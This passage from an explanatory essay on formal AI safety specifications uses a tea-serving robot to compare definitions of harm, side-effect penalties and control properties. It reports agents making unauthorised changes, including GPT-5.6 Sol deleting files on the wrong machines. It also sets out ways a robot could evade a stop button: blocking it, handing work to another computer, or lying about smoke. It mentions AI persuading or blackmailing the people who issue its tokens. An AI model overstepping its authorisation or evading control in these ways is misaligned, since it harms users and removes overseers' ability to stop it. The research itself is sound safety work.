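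They also proved that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, they subtract a penalty for harm, so that the agent maximises U − λh, where λ is its *harm aversion*. With any λ above zero, the agent prefers Treatment 1.

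Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on the default action. If Batman would keep them by default, keeping them does no harm. If Robin had already paid for them in a shop, the clerk's default would be to hand them over, so keeping them would harm Robin. To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues offer a second version of the definition, in which the user chooses which causal routes count. Suppose Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. The user can exclude the route through Eve's behaviour. Eve then stays idle in the comparison, as she did in fact, and Alice's theft counts as harm.

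### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues build pre-emption into the definition itself. They use a notion of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. An event *x* rather than an alternative *x′* causes an outcome *o* rather than *o′* if three conditions hold:

- Both *x* and *o* actually happened.
- For some set of other variables, possibly empty, changing *x* to *x′* while holding that set at its actual values changes *o* to *o′*.
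- No part of *x* is superfluous.

Given a utility function u and a *default utility* d, the event *x* harms a person if two further conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d. The outcome is worse for her than the default.
- H2: For some alternative *x′* and some better outcome *o′*, *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than *o′*.

The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him. In the golf clubs example, H2 is true, but the default is that Robin has no clubs, so H1 is false and Batman did not harm him.

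Changing only the model's default can change the verdict. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They consider this an advantage, because people who disagree about whether somebody suffered harm can see exactly where they disagree.

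Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternative actions the model includes. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, an automated car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, may need ten seconds to take over, so the software steers into the safety fence, injuring him far less than doing nothing would have. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob, but they reserve the term *strict harm* for cases in which the alternative would not have been even worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved clear. If the model includes alerting him as an option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

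Richens and colleagues answered with a counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, so it seems odd to blame the officer. But the definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired. The rescue then succeeds, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. This verdict is doubtful, even though the same step gives the right verdict on Batman. Richens and colleagues avoid it only by letting the user decide which facts to hold fixed, and Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller tailor the result.

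### Degrees of harm and many people

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) turns the yes-or-no definition into an amount. If *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than *o′*, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and if several alternatives qualify, the largest value counts. A person thus loses at most the distance from the default down to what she got, however splendid the alternative.

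To apply this formula, Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured and compare each treatment with all the other options, including the other treatment. The 20 per cent of patients whom Treatment 2 kills all count as harmed, because the drug killed them before the disease could. Treatment 1 harms those who die on it but would have lived on Treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. Both groups of researchers therefore prefer Treatment 1, but they disagree about whether Treatment 1 harms anyone.

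Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This is true, and it would be a decisive objection to a rule that only minimised harm. Under the rule Richens and colleagues propose, however, withholding Treatment 2 scores 0.5 and giving it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the doctor gives it unless λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues respond that medical researchers normally compare a drug with a placebo, not with the best drug for each patient.

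When the outcome is uncertain, one can average the harm over the possible cases, but the result again depends on the default. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at utility 0.5, while surgery either restores her to full health or, with a small probability p, kills her. If the default is full health, minimising expected harm favours surgery. If she has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the same rule favours the medicine.

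Beckers and colleagues also let the user weight the probabilities, since people often treat familiar small risks, such as a fatal crash on an ordinary drive, as zero. That may describe people well, but it is dangerous in a specification, because a weight of zero would exclude a one-in-a-million risk of injury per trip however many robots were at work.

Adding up harm across people raises a fairness problem. A policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if all of them belong to one poor minority than if they were selected at random. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a penalty α whenever the average harm in some group exceeds the overall average by more than β. Someone has to name the groups in advance and choose α and β. For the tea robot, one group might be households with a glass door that its sensors fail to detect.

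### Objectives without counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues proved that penalising bad outcomes in training is not guaranteed to prevent harm. They call an objective *factual* if it can be computed from the context, the action and the outcome, as a reward function or ratings from human judges can. An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem assumes that the person's utility depends on outcomes for the default action and at least two others. It shows that, for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes could make an agent that maximises the objective act in a strictly harmful way, even if its designers retrain it in the new conditions.

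A simplified version of the proof uses two worlds. In both, Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients. In one world, all of those patients would have recovered untreated, so the treatment harms 20 in 100. In the other, they would all have died anyway, so it harms nobody. A third treatment also saves 80 in 100, but harms 10 in 100 in both worlds. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both worlds, because the outcome statistics are identical. If it scores one treatment higher than the other, that treatment is the more harmful one in one of the worlds. If the scores are equal, the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid the more harmful treatment in either world.

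The theorem proves that a bad change exists, but not that it is likely. The proof also shows that the alternative, an agent that subtracts harm from its objective, chooses correctly only if it knows which of the two worlds it is in, and it cannot learn that from the outcome statistics either.

Penalising risk doesn't solve the problem. In another example from the paper, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up to twentyfold, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because the trade doesn't reduce the market variance the assistant is penalised for. It scales or cancels the investment instead. An assistant with a harm aversion above about 12 makes the trade.

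Richens and colleagues then tried their method on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which other researchers had fitted to data from several randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero, and utility was the reduction in symptoms. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day without harm aversion and 17.3 mg with harm aversion set at λ = 100. Near the best dose, they could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the average improvement.

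"Harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug. The model does not include side effects. The calculation also assumes that chance variation unrelated to the dose would have been the same for a patient at either dose, and so cancels out. No trial can test that assumption, because one patient cannot receive two different doses at the same time under identical conditions. The experiment shows that harm aversion can change a decision with little loss of benefit, but the 90 per cent figure comes from the model, not from measurements on patients.

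### A scald and a refusal

The definition from Richens and colleagues is easy to apply to the tea robot once someone has chosen the numbers. Suppose the resident's utility is 1.0 if she gets her tea without injury, 0.9 if she goes without tea, and 0.3 if the tea scalds her. If the robot stays on its dock, she goes without tea. If it delivers the tea carefully, with a lid on the cup, she gets it without injury. The harm is then:

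| What the robot did | Default: stay on the dock | Default: deliver carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over tea that scalded her | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Refused to bring tea | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 |

If, under the model, even a careful delivery had a 20 per cent chance of scalding her that day, the 0.7 would fall to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The scald counts as harm under either default. If the default is a robot on its dock, the refusal is harmless, and so is a refusal to fetch her heart medicine. A family that relies on the robot for care would not accept that default, though one that bought it as a toy might.

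For any such calculation, people have to supply these inputs:

| Input | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Variables, equations and background probabilities | The same |
| Value of each outcome | A utility function for each person affected | The same |
| Standard of comparison | A default action or policy | A default utility and a list of alternative actions |
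| Causal routes that count | The user's choice, where pre-emption matters | None, since the definition searches all of them |
| Use of the result | A harm aversion λ or a limit on expected harm | Weights for probabilities and a rule for adding up people |

A definition of harm also depends on whose causal model it uses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's internal model. Given a situation in which a baseline decision turned out well, the definition uses the outcome the system would expect from a different decision. A robot that wrongly represents tea at 90°C as safe would expect no harm from serving it, so a specification meant to protect people needs a model that somebody has checked against the world.

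Once every input is specified, checking for harm requires only computation, but this can be slow. Beckers and colleagues proved that deciding whether an event caused harm under their definition is *DP-complete*, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most models of harm to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt this, and point out that even their dosing model has a continuous range of doses, which no program can list one by one. Dropping the option of holding other variables fixed makes the calculation fast, but pre-emption becomes a problem again.

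### What data can establish

A large randomised trial can show that half of untreated patients survive and that 80 per cent of patients on Treatment 2 do, but not how many of those who died on the treatment would have lived without it. That group could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent of all treated patients, since 20 per cent died. Treatment 1 has identical trial results, so the same range applies. The example's harm rates of 0 and 10 per cent therefore differ only because of assumptions about how the drugs work.

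Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm wherever the causal model is unknown. The true harm then cannot exceed the calculated figure, which is what a safety specification needs. But this makes the two treatments look equally harmful, and the definition was motivated by the difference between them.

When a specification limits only the absolute risk of harm, designers who can keep the risk below that limit don't need to know whether the harm would have happened anyway. A robot that scalded the resident in only 9 of 100,000 histories would pass Dalrymple's limit of 10, however many of those scalds she would have suffered without the robot.

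### The dispute among statisticians

Some statisticians think medicine should do without counterfactual harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast it with *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a patient receives a treatment even though patients with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than with an alternative. An ideal trial can measure those averages. The two treatments in the example are equally good by this standard. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that interventionist harm fits medical ethics better than counterfactual harm does. A doctor who picks one of two treatments with equal average results has taken due care, even though some of her patients would have done better on the other.

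Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl disagree. They want doctors to consider the probabilities of benefit and harm separately, and they interpret "first, do no harm" as a reason to give harm more weight. They also recommend combining trials with records of what patients chose for themselves, which can narrow the possible range for how many people a treatment harms. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that doctors can use the same records without counterfactuals, by treating a patient's own inclination to take the drug as one more feature and comparing average results among patients who share it.

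Mueller and Pearl objected strongly to the suggestion that a rational decision-maker could leave out counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), where they analysed Mueller and Pearl's examples and derived a general result that the two approaches always agree about harm. Both camps would therefore make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

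An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* from 2026 helps clarify what remains in dispute. If the only outcomes are life and death, the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm equals the average effect of the treatment, so a doctor who weighs benefit and harm equally will make the same choices as one who looks only at average effects. Their choices can differ when harm gets extra weight, and more patients can die as a result. If Treatment 2 were the only one available, a doctor with a harm aversion (λ) above 3 would withhold it, and 50 patients in 100 would die instead of 20. Setting λ means deciding whether a death that a robot causes should count for more than one it fails to prevent, which is a moral question.

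*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both kinds of information. When one action is better on average than another, it defines the *harm rate* as the share of people in a given state who would do worse under the better action. This is meant to restrain training methods that optimize the average too aggressively. For the robot, a new way of carrying cups might reduce scalds overall but increase them for residents with a tremor, and a limit on the harm rate could rule it out. The harm rate is still a counterfactual quantity, so it needs either assumptions or bounds.

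### Rankings that go in circles

Another objection applies when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, which a patient carries without being ill.

| Option | Outcomes within a year |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong drugs, 1/2 recover with side effects |
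| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs, 1/6 recover without side effects |

They rank the outcomes, from worst to best, as death, resistance to strong drugs, resistance to weak drugs, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. At least half of all patients then do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, without either switch harming more patients than it helped, and still leave most patients worse off than with no treatment.

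The circle arises because the rule counts how many people do worse, not how much worse they do. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which can never produce a circle. But the ranking then depends on the utilities chosen. One plausible-looking set puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order reverses the ranking of the three options.

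The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues gives every option a single score, so it also avoids the circle as long as the default stays the same. But suppose the robot's maker tests each software update for harm using the previous version as the default, and approves the update if it makes no more residents worse off than better off. Every update could pass, and the third version could still leave most residents worse off than the first. A specification of this kind should therefore compare every version with one fixed default.

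### Harm in one setting

Safety engineers usually take one product in one setting, list the injuries that people could suffer there, and limit the conditions that lead to those injuries, so they rarely need a definition of harm that covers every hypothetical case. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argued for bringing this practice to AI through an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which designers intend a system to work. Engineers can use this description to determine the hazards and harms.

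For the tea robot, the domain might be one adult with normal feeling in her hands, who takes tea in a lidded cup in her own living room. The engineers could then write, with an invented figure:

G (handing_over → (temperature ≤ 55 °C and lid_closed))

This is an ordinary safety property, which a monitor can check with a thermometer and a sensor in the lid. It contains no counterfactual, utility function or default. The value judgement is in the choice of 55, since cooler tea scalds fewer people but is less enjoyable to drink. Engineers could use a comparative definition of harm to choose that number, estimating how many scalds the robot would add at each temperature to those that residents inflict on themselves. The verifier would then check only the resulting limit.

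The rule is reliable only under the conditions the engineers analyzed. If a toddler visits, or the resident loses feeling in her fingers, 55 °C may be too hot, and the engineers have to repeat the analysis. A family that counts refusing to serve the tea as harm must add a separate requirement that the tea arrives.

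## Can unwanted side effects be limited without listing them all?

Under the second clause of its specification, the tea robot must not disturb the home needlessly. On its way to the kettle, it could knock over a vase, park in front of the bathroom door or drain a battery that also powers the resident's stairlift. Its designers can write a rule against each of these, but the robot may still ruin the carpet or let the cat out.

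In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in logic, the *frame problem*. A logical description of an action has to state what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. "The robot lifts the cup" does not by itself imply that the vase stays where it was. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a naive description could need close to 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians later found compact ways to state that nothing changes unless an axiom implies that it does.

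*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) calls avoiding side effects a version of the frame problem, since designers know what they want done but cannot list everything they want left alone. The compact axioms don't solve this version, because they help a robot predict that the vase will break but don't give it a reason to avoid breaking it.

### Measuring how much the robot changes

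An *impact measure* is a number for how far a system has changed its surroundings, whatever the change may be. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract it from the reward for the task, so that at each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent reaches, and s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison. The deviation d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

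One simple deviation measure asks whether the agent can still get from its present state to the baseline state. This works badly, because the penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change. An agent that has broken one vase then loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, looks at every state and averages the losses:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

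The sum runs over all states x in the set S. In its simplest form, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x in any number of steps, and 0 otherwise. A discounted form gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen or the living room, and a vase between the rooms can be intact or broken, which makes four possible states. The robot starts in the kitchen with the vase intact. It can walk around the vase or straight through it, breaking it, but it cannot mend it. In the baseline, the robot does nothing, so all four states remain reachable.

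| State after the trip | States still within reach | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Living room, vase intact | All four | 0 |
| Living room, vase broken | The two with a broken vase | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5 |

If the trip earns 10 points and the detour loses 1 point, walking through the vase scores 10 − 0.5β and walking around it scores 9. The robot takes the detour whenever β is above 2, even without a rule about vases.

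The measure also penalises irreversible changes that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. Similarly, the robot can't make tea without using up a teabag. Once the states also record whether the teabag is used, there are eight of them, and making tea has a deviation of 0.5 if the robot takes the detour and 0.75 if it breaks the vase. The robot prefers the detour if β is above 4, but prefers to make no tea if β is above 18, so the designers have to find a value in between.

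Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i after taking action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

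Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where λ is the strength of the penalty and Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Breaking a vase lowers the value of every goal that involves the vase, so the penalty can reflect the loss even when the goals are randomly generated. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, partly to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch.

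### Three baselines and their faults

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the home as it was when the robot was switched on. A robot with this baseline has an incentive to stop people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the dish, so the agent takes it off the belt first. In the same way, the home robot might stop the resident from eating biscuits.

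A second baseline is the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing throughout, which is also the comparison in ARIA's harm formula. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But this baseline may lead the robot to undo what it has achieved. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. A tea robot could deliver the tea and then pour it away, because there would have been no tea without the robot.

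To remove that incentive, Turner and colleagues compare each action with *doing nothing from this step on*. The agent is penalized once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. But this *stepwise* baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot plugs the sink and turns on the tap, the floor is still dry one step later. By the time the sink overflows, the flood happens whether or not the robot acts, so the baseline includes it. Simulating the future with and without the action, and comparing the later outcomes, fixes this.

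Doing nothing can also be dangerous in the middle of a task. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent might take its hands off the wheel because that seems least disruptive. Following the road would be a safer default, but then somebody has to define a suitable default for every task.

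### Experiments in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations on *gridworlds*, simulated boards of a few squares. They trained an agent for 10,000 episodes in each and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

| Gridworld | Desired behaviour | Score without a penalty | Penalties that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Reach the goal and leave the dish alone | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting state as baseline |
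| Vase | Take the vase off the belt and keep it off | 0.98 | Five of eight variants with doing nothing throughout as baseline |
| Box | Push a box aside, not into a corner | 0 | The simple reachability measure with every baseline |

Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline. But in two of the worlds, an agent without any penalty already behaved well most of the time, and a badly chosen penalty caused the trouble. The experiment also favored the penalties that succeeded, because Krakovna and colleagues kept the best-scoring of eight values of β for each one, using a score that encoded the designers' true preferences. The maker of a home robot would have no such score to use for tuning.

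Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary goals. Their full method, which looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, had the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability did so in three, and an agent without a penalty in two. They attributed the difference between the two measures to the baseline and the penalty on gains, and expected relative reachability to pass all five with the same design. In the box world, about five random goals were enough. However, the method was sensitive to λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished a task that required it to reach a goal square.

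These worlds had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to be harder. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to the number of its living neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for green patterns, and the benchmark tests whether the agent leaves them alone. To measure the damage, they simulated each level with and without the agent, sampled 1,000 further states from each simulation, and calculated how far the average positions of the green cells had shifted.

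They also trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Safety was poor even at the best setting, and stronger penalties led agents to do nothing. Where some cells generated new life at random, the penalty caused the interference fault again by encouraging agents to destroy those cells.

Turner and colleagues then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network had derived from random exploration. They compared the method with the same training algorithm without a penalty.

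| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with random growth | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About equal |

One arbitrary goal thus prevented much of the damage, which suggests that breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once. But the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. In the removal task, the agent trained with the crude starting-state penalty did less damage than the one trained with the new method, but it also earned less reward. With a strong enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

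### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents based on language models now change real files, calendars and mailboxes. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a benchmark paper from October 2026, tests their side effects without measuring any distance between states. For each task, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes that the user has authorised, and counts everything else as *collateral damage*:

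CD(τ) = W(τ) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

W(τ) is the set of changes the agent made during the trace τ. The symbol \ removes the changes the user authorised and a few bookkeeping changes that follow automatically. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that also comments on the internal ticket about the outage causes collateral damage, even if the comment is helpful.

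Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each attempted 201 office tasks once and caused collateral damage in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent among models that completed similar shares of their tasks. Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8 per cent of these runs they made a change first. Where the request was clear, 4.1 per cent of the successful runs still included an unauthorised change, which a test of task completion alone would have missed.

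Listing the permitted changes can be more practical than trying to list every forbidden one, because the request limits which changes belong on the list and can keep it short. People may still disagree about which changes are permitted. Three outside annotators agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the 78 changes for which they had a clear majority, and split on others. The benchmark also doesn't weight changes by severity, so a stray comment counts as much as an email to the wrong customer.

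The approach depends on software that records each change as an edit to a named object, as office software does. A robot that carries a cup across a room also warms the air, wears the carpet and uses electricity. To single out the harmful changes, its designers would first have to authorise all the harmless ones, which are also impossible to list in full.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a related problem in earlier coding models, which were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the model was working. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. A coding agent that restores every file to its starting state repeats the fault in the sushi example, because it erases the user's work along with its own. The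 right baseline is the state the files would be in if only the user had worked on them. According to *GPT-5.5* (2026), an analysis of a later model's system card, the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.86 to 0.90. Undoing only the model's own changes remained harder, though the score for it rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

In the summer of 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol complained that it had deleted files and databases without asking. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI had documented before the release. A user asked the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. It could not find them, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7, ended the programs running on them and deleted working files. OpenAI explained that the model tended to assume it could delete things unless somebody had clearly forbidden it. A list of authorised changes would have stopped the model,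 since machines 5, 6 and 7 were not on it. An impact measure would have penalised the loss of unsaved work, but it would have penalised the deletions the user requested just as much.

OpenAI later tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Training can evidently reduce this kind of overreach a great deal. But the test covers only one kind of situation, so it does not show how large side effects could be in others.

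Some developers approximate reversibility with labels, relying on somebody's judgement about each tool instead of calculating reachability. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains that a common standard for connecting models to tools lets a provider mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but these marks are only advisory. One runtime guard, POLAR, blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

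### From a penalty to a specification

A penalty is not yet a specification, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. A verifier needs a limit, for example:

P≥0.999 [ G d(sₜ; s′ₜ) ≤ τ ]

With probability at least 99.9 per cent, the deviation never exceeds a threshold τ. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) address the related problem of choosing the penalty's strength. They adjust it during use so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays near a chosen target.

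The eight-state example shows how hard it is to choose the threshold τ. A threshold of 0.6 permits making tea, which has a deviation of 0.5, and forbids making tea and breaking the vase, which has a deviation of 0.75. But it also permits breaking the vase without making tea, which has a deviation of 0.5 as well. If the designers add a chipped vase to the states, alongside the intact and broken ones, the deviation for breaking the vase alone rises to 0.67 and the action becomes forbidden, although nothing in the house has changed. If they leave the vase out of the states, breaking it has no deviation at all. Designers who use an impact measure therefore don't have to list the harms, but they still have to list the things that could be harmed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, possibly learned from human feedback. That would make the threshold more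 meaningful, but designers would again have to determine what people value.

Someone must also choose how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.996 per step. If a step lasts one second, an effect that begins 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) later counts for less than 2 per cent of an immediate one, so damage from a slow leak under a sink would have little weight.

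All of these comparisons need a world model that can simulate the home without the robot's action. The gridworld experiments had a perfect model. Exact relative reachability also compares every pair of states, and a home described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and therefore about 10¹⁸ pairs. Attainable utility preservation avoids this by learning its Q-values, but a verifier could rely on learned values only if someone had established how wrong they could be. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots built on large AI models, finds that current demonstrations mostly involve limited tasks, short deployments or controlled settings. None offers a general guarantee of safe operation over long tasks in arbitrary homes.

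Small effects can each pass a check and still add up to serious damage. If the robot's wheels remove a thousandth of the varnish on each trip, no single trip exceeds a sensible limit, but at ten trips a day the floor is bare after 100 days. The stepwise baseline makes this worse because it treats earlier wear as part of the starting state. A running total that never resets would catch the damage, but the designers would then need to know how the floor would look after 100 days in which the resident had fetched her own tea. It is easier to inspect the floor and write an ordinary rule about varnish, but designers can do this only if they have thought of that particular side effect.

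When several machines share a home, testing each one separately for side effects can miss harm they cause together, even with a perfect model. Suppose a shared battery holds 10 units, a stairlift needs 4 of them, and five other devices draw 2 each. Together the five devices empty the battery, and the lift stops. If any one of them had stayed idle, only 2 units would have remained, still too few for the lift, so a test of that device alone would find that it did not stop the lift. To catch the failure, a specification has to compare what happened with what would have happened if all five had stayed idle. Someone therefore has to model the five devices together, even if five different companies made them.

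## Can loss of human control be written as a checkable property?

The third clause of the robot's specification is to stay under the resident's control. The simplest formal version concerns a stop button:

G (pressed → F[0,5] halted)

A specification can require the robot to halt within five seconds whenever the resident presses stop. This is a safety property, like the ten-minute limit on tea. An engineer can prove that the code satisfies it, given assumptions about the brakes and the radio link.

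But the rule covers only what follows a press. A robot could satisfy it and still escape control in several ways:

- It parks in front of the button, so that nobody can press it. The specification is then vacuous, because its triggering condition never occurs.
- It hands the task to a program on another computer, which carries on after the robot has halted.
- It tells the resident that the smoke in the kitchen is steam, so she sees no reason to press.

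A rule that the path to the button must stay clear would prevent the robot from parking in the way. A rule that everything the robot has started must stop when the robot stops would cover the other program, if engineers can trace what the robot has started. No similar rule would address the lie about the smoke, because the button, the radio link and the brakes all work.

Control therefore involves three kinds of conditions. Some concern mechanisms, such as a working stop channel. Others concern any incentive the system has to avoid being stopped, and its power to do so. The rest concern people, who need enough knowledge and ability to make a real decision.

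### Mechanisms

Conditions on mechanisms are the easiest to write. Some invented examples for the tea robot:

| Mechanism | Rule |
|---|---|
| Stop channel | The robot halts if it has received no test signal from the button for 60 seconds. |
| Expiring licence | The robot never runs after the expiry time on its licence. |
| Copying | The number of running copies never exceeds the number licensed. |
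| Spending | The robot never spends more than £20 in a day. |
| Computing power | The robot's programs never run on more than one processor. |

These are all safety properties about quantities a computer can record. With the test signal, a cut wire stops the robot instead of putting it beyond human control. But a monitor is of little use if the robot can rewrite it.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building the check into the hardware. People write the specification with help from AI. An AI system then produces *proof-carrying code*, which is a program together with a proof that it meets the specification. The hardware runs the program only if the proof passes the check. Nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof, because a false proof does not pass. The checker can be very simple. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line one for general mathematics.

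They call such a device *provably compliant hardware*, and they extend the idea from programs to physical actions, so that a drone or a DNA synthesiser would check a formal rule before acting. Several of their suggestions directly concern control. A program could carry an expiry date, which the hardware checks against its own clock. A location sensor could confine a system to permitted places. A processor could also require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. If the tokens expire quickly, the issuer can shut down every system that depends on them by issuing no more.

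Shorter token lifetimes let the issuer stop a system sooner but make accidental shutdowns more likely. If tokens last 24 hours, a system can run for up to a day after the issuer cuts it off, but if they last five minutes, a six-minute network failure stops everything, including machines that people need.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. This is a reason to seek proofs, but a proof applies to a physical device only if the model matches the device. For example, if someone feeds a robot's location sensor a false signal, the robot can leave its permitted area even though the proof is still valid. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy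 sensors and formal models of tampering among the unsolved problems.

The tokens also make human control depend on the people who issue them. A system breaks no rule if it persuades the issuer to keep issuing tokens, or if a hospital can no longer work without it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they want to avoid giving small groups too much power. They would rather have a network of devices enforce conditions that people have agreed on in advance. This approach requires the conditions to be right, and Tegmark and Omohundro leave open which general principles can be made precise enough for hardware to check.

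### Red lines

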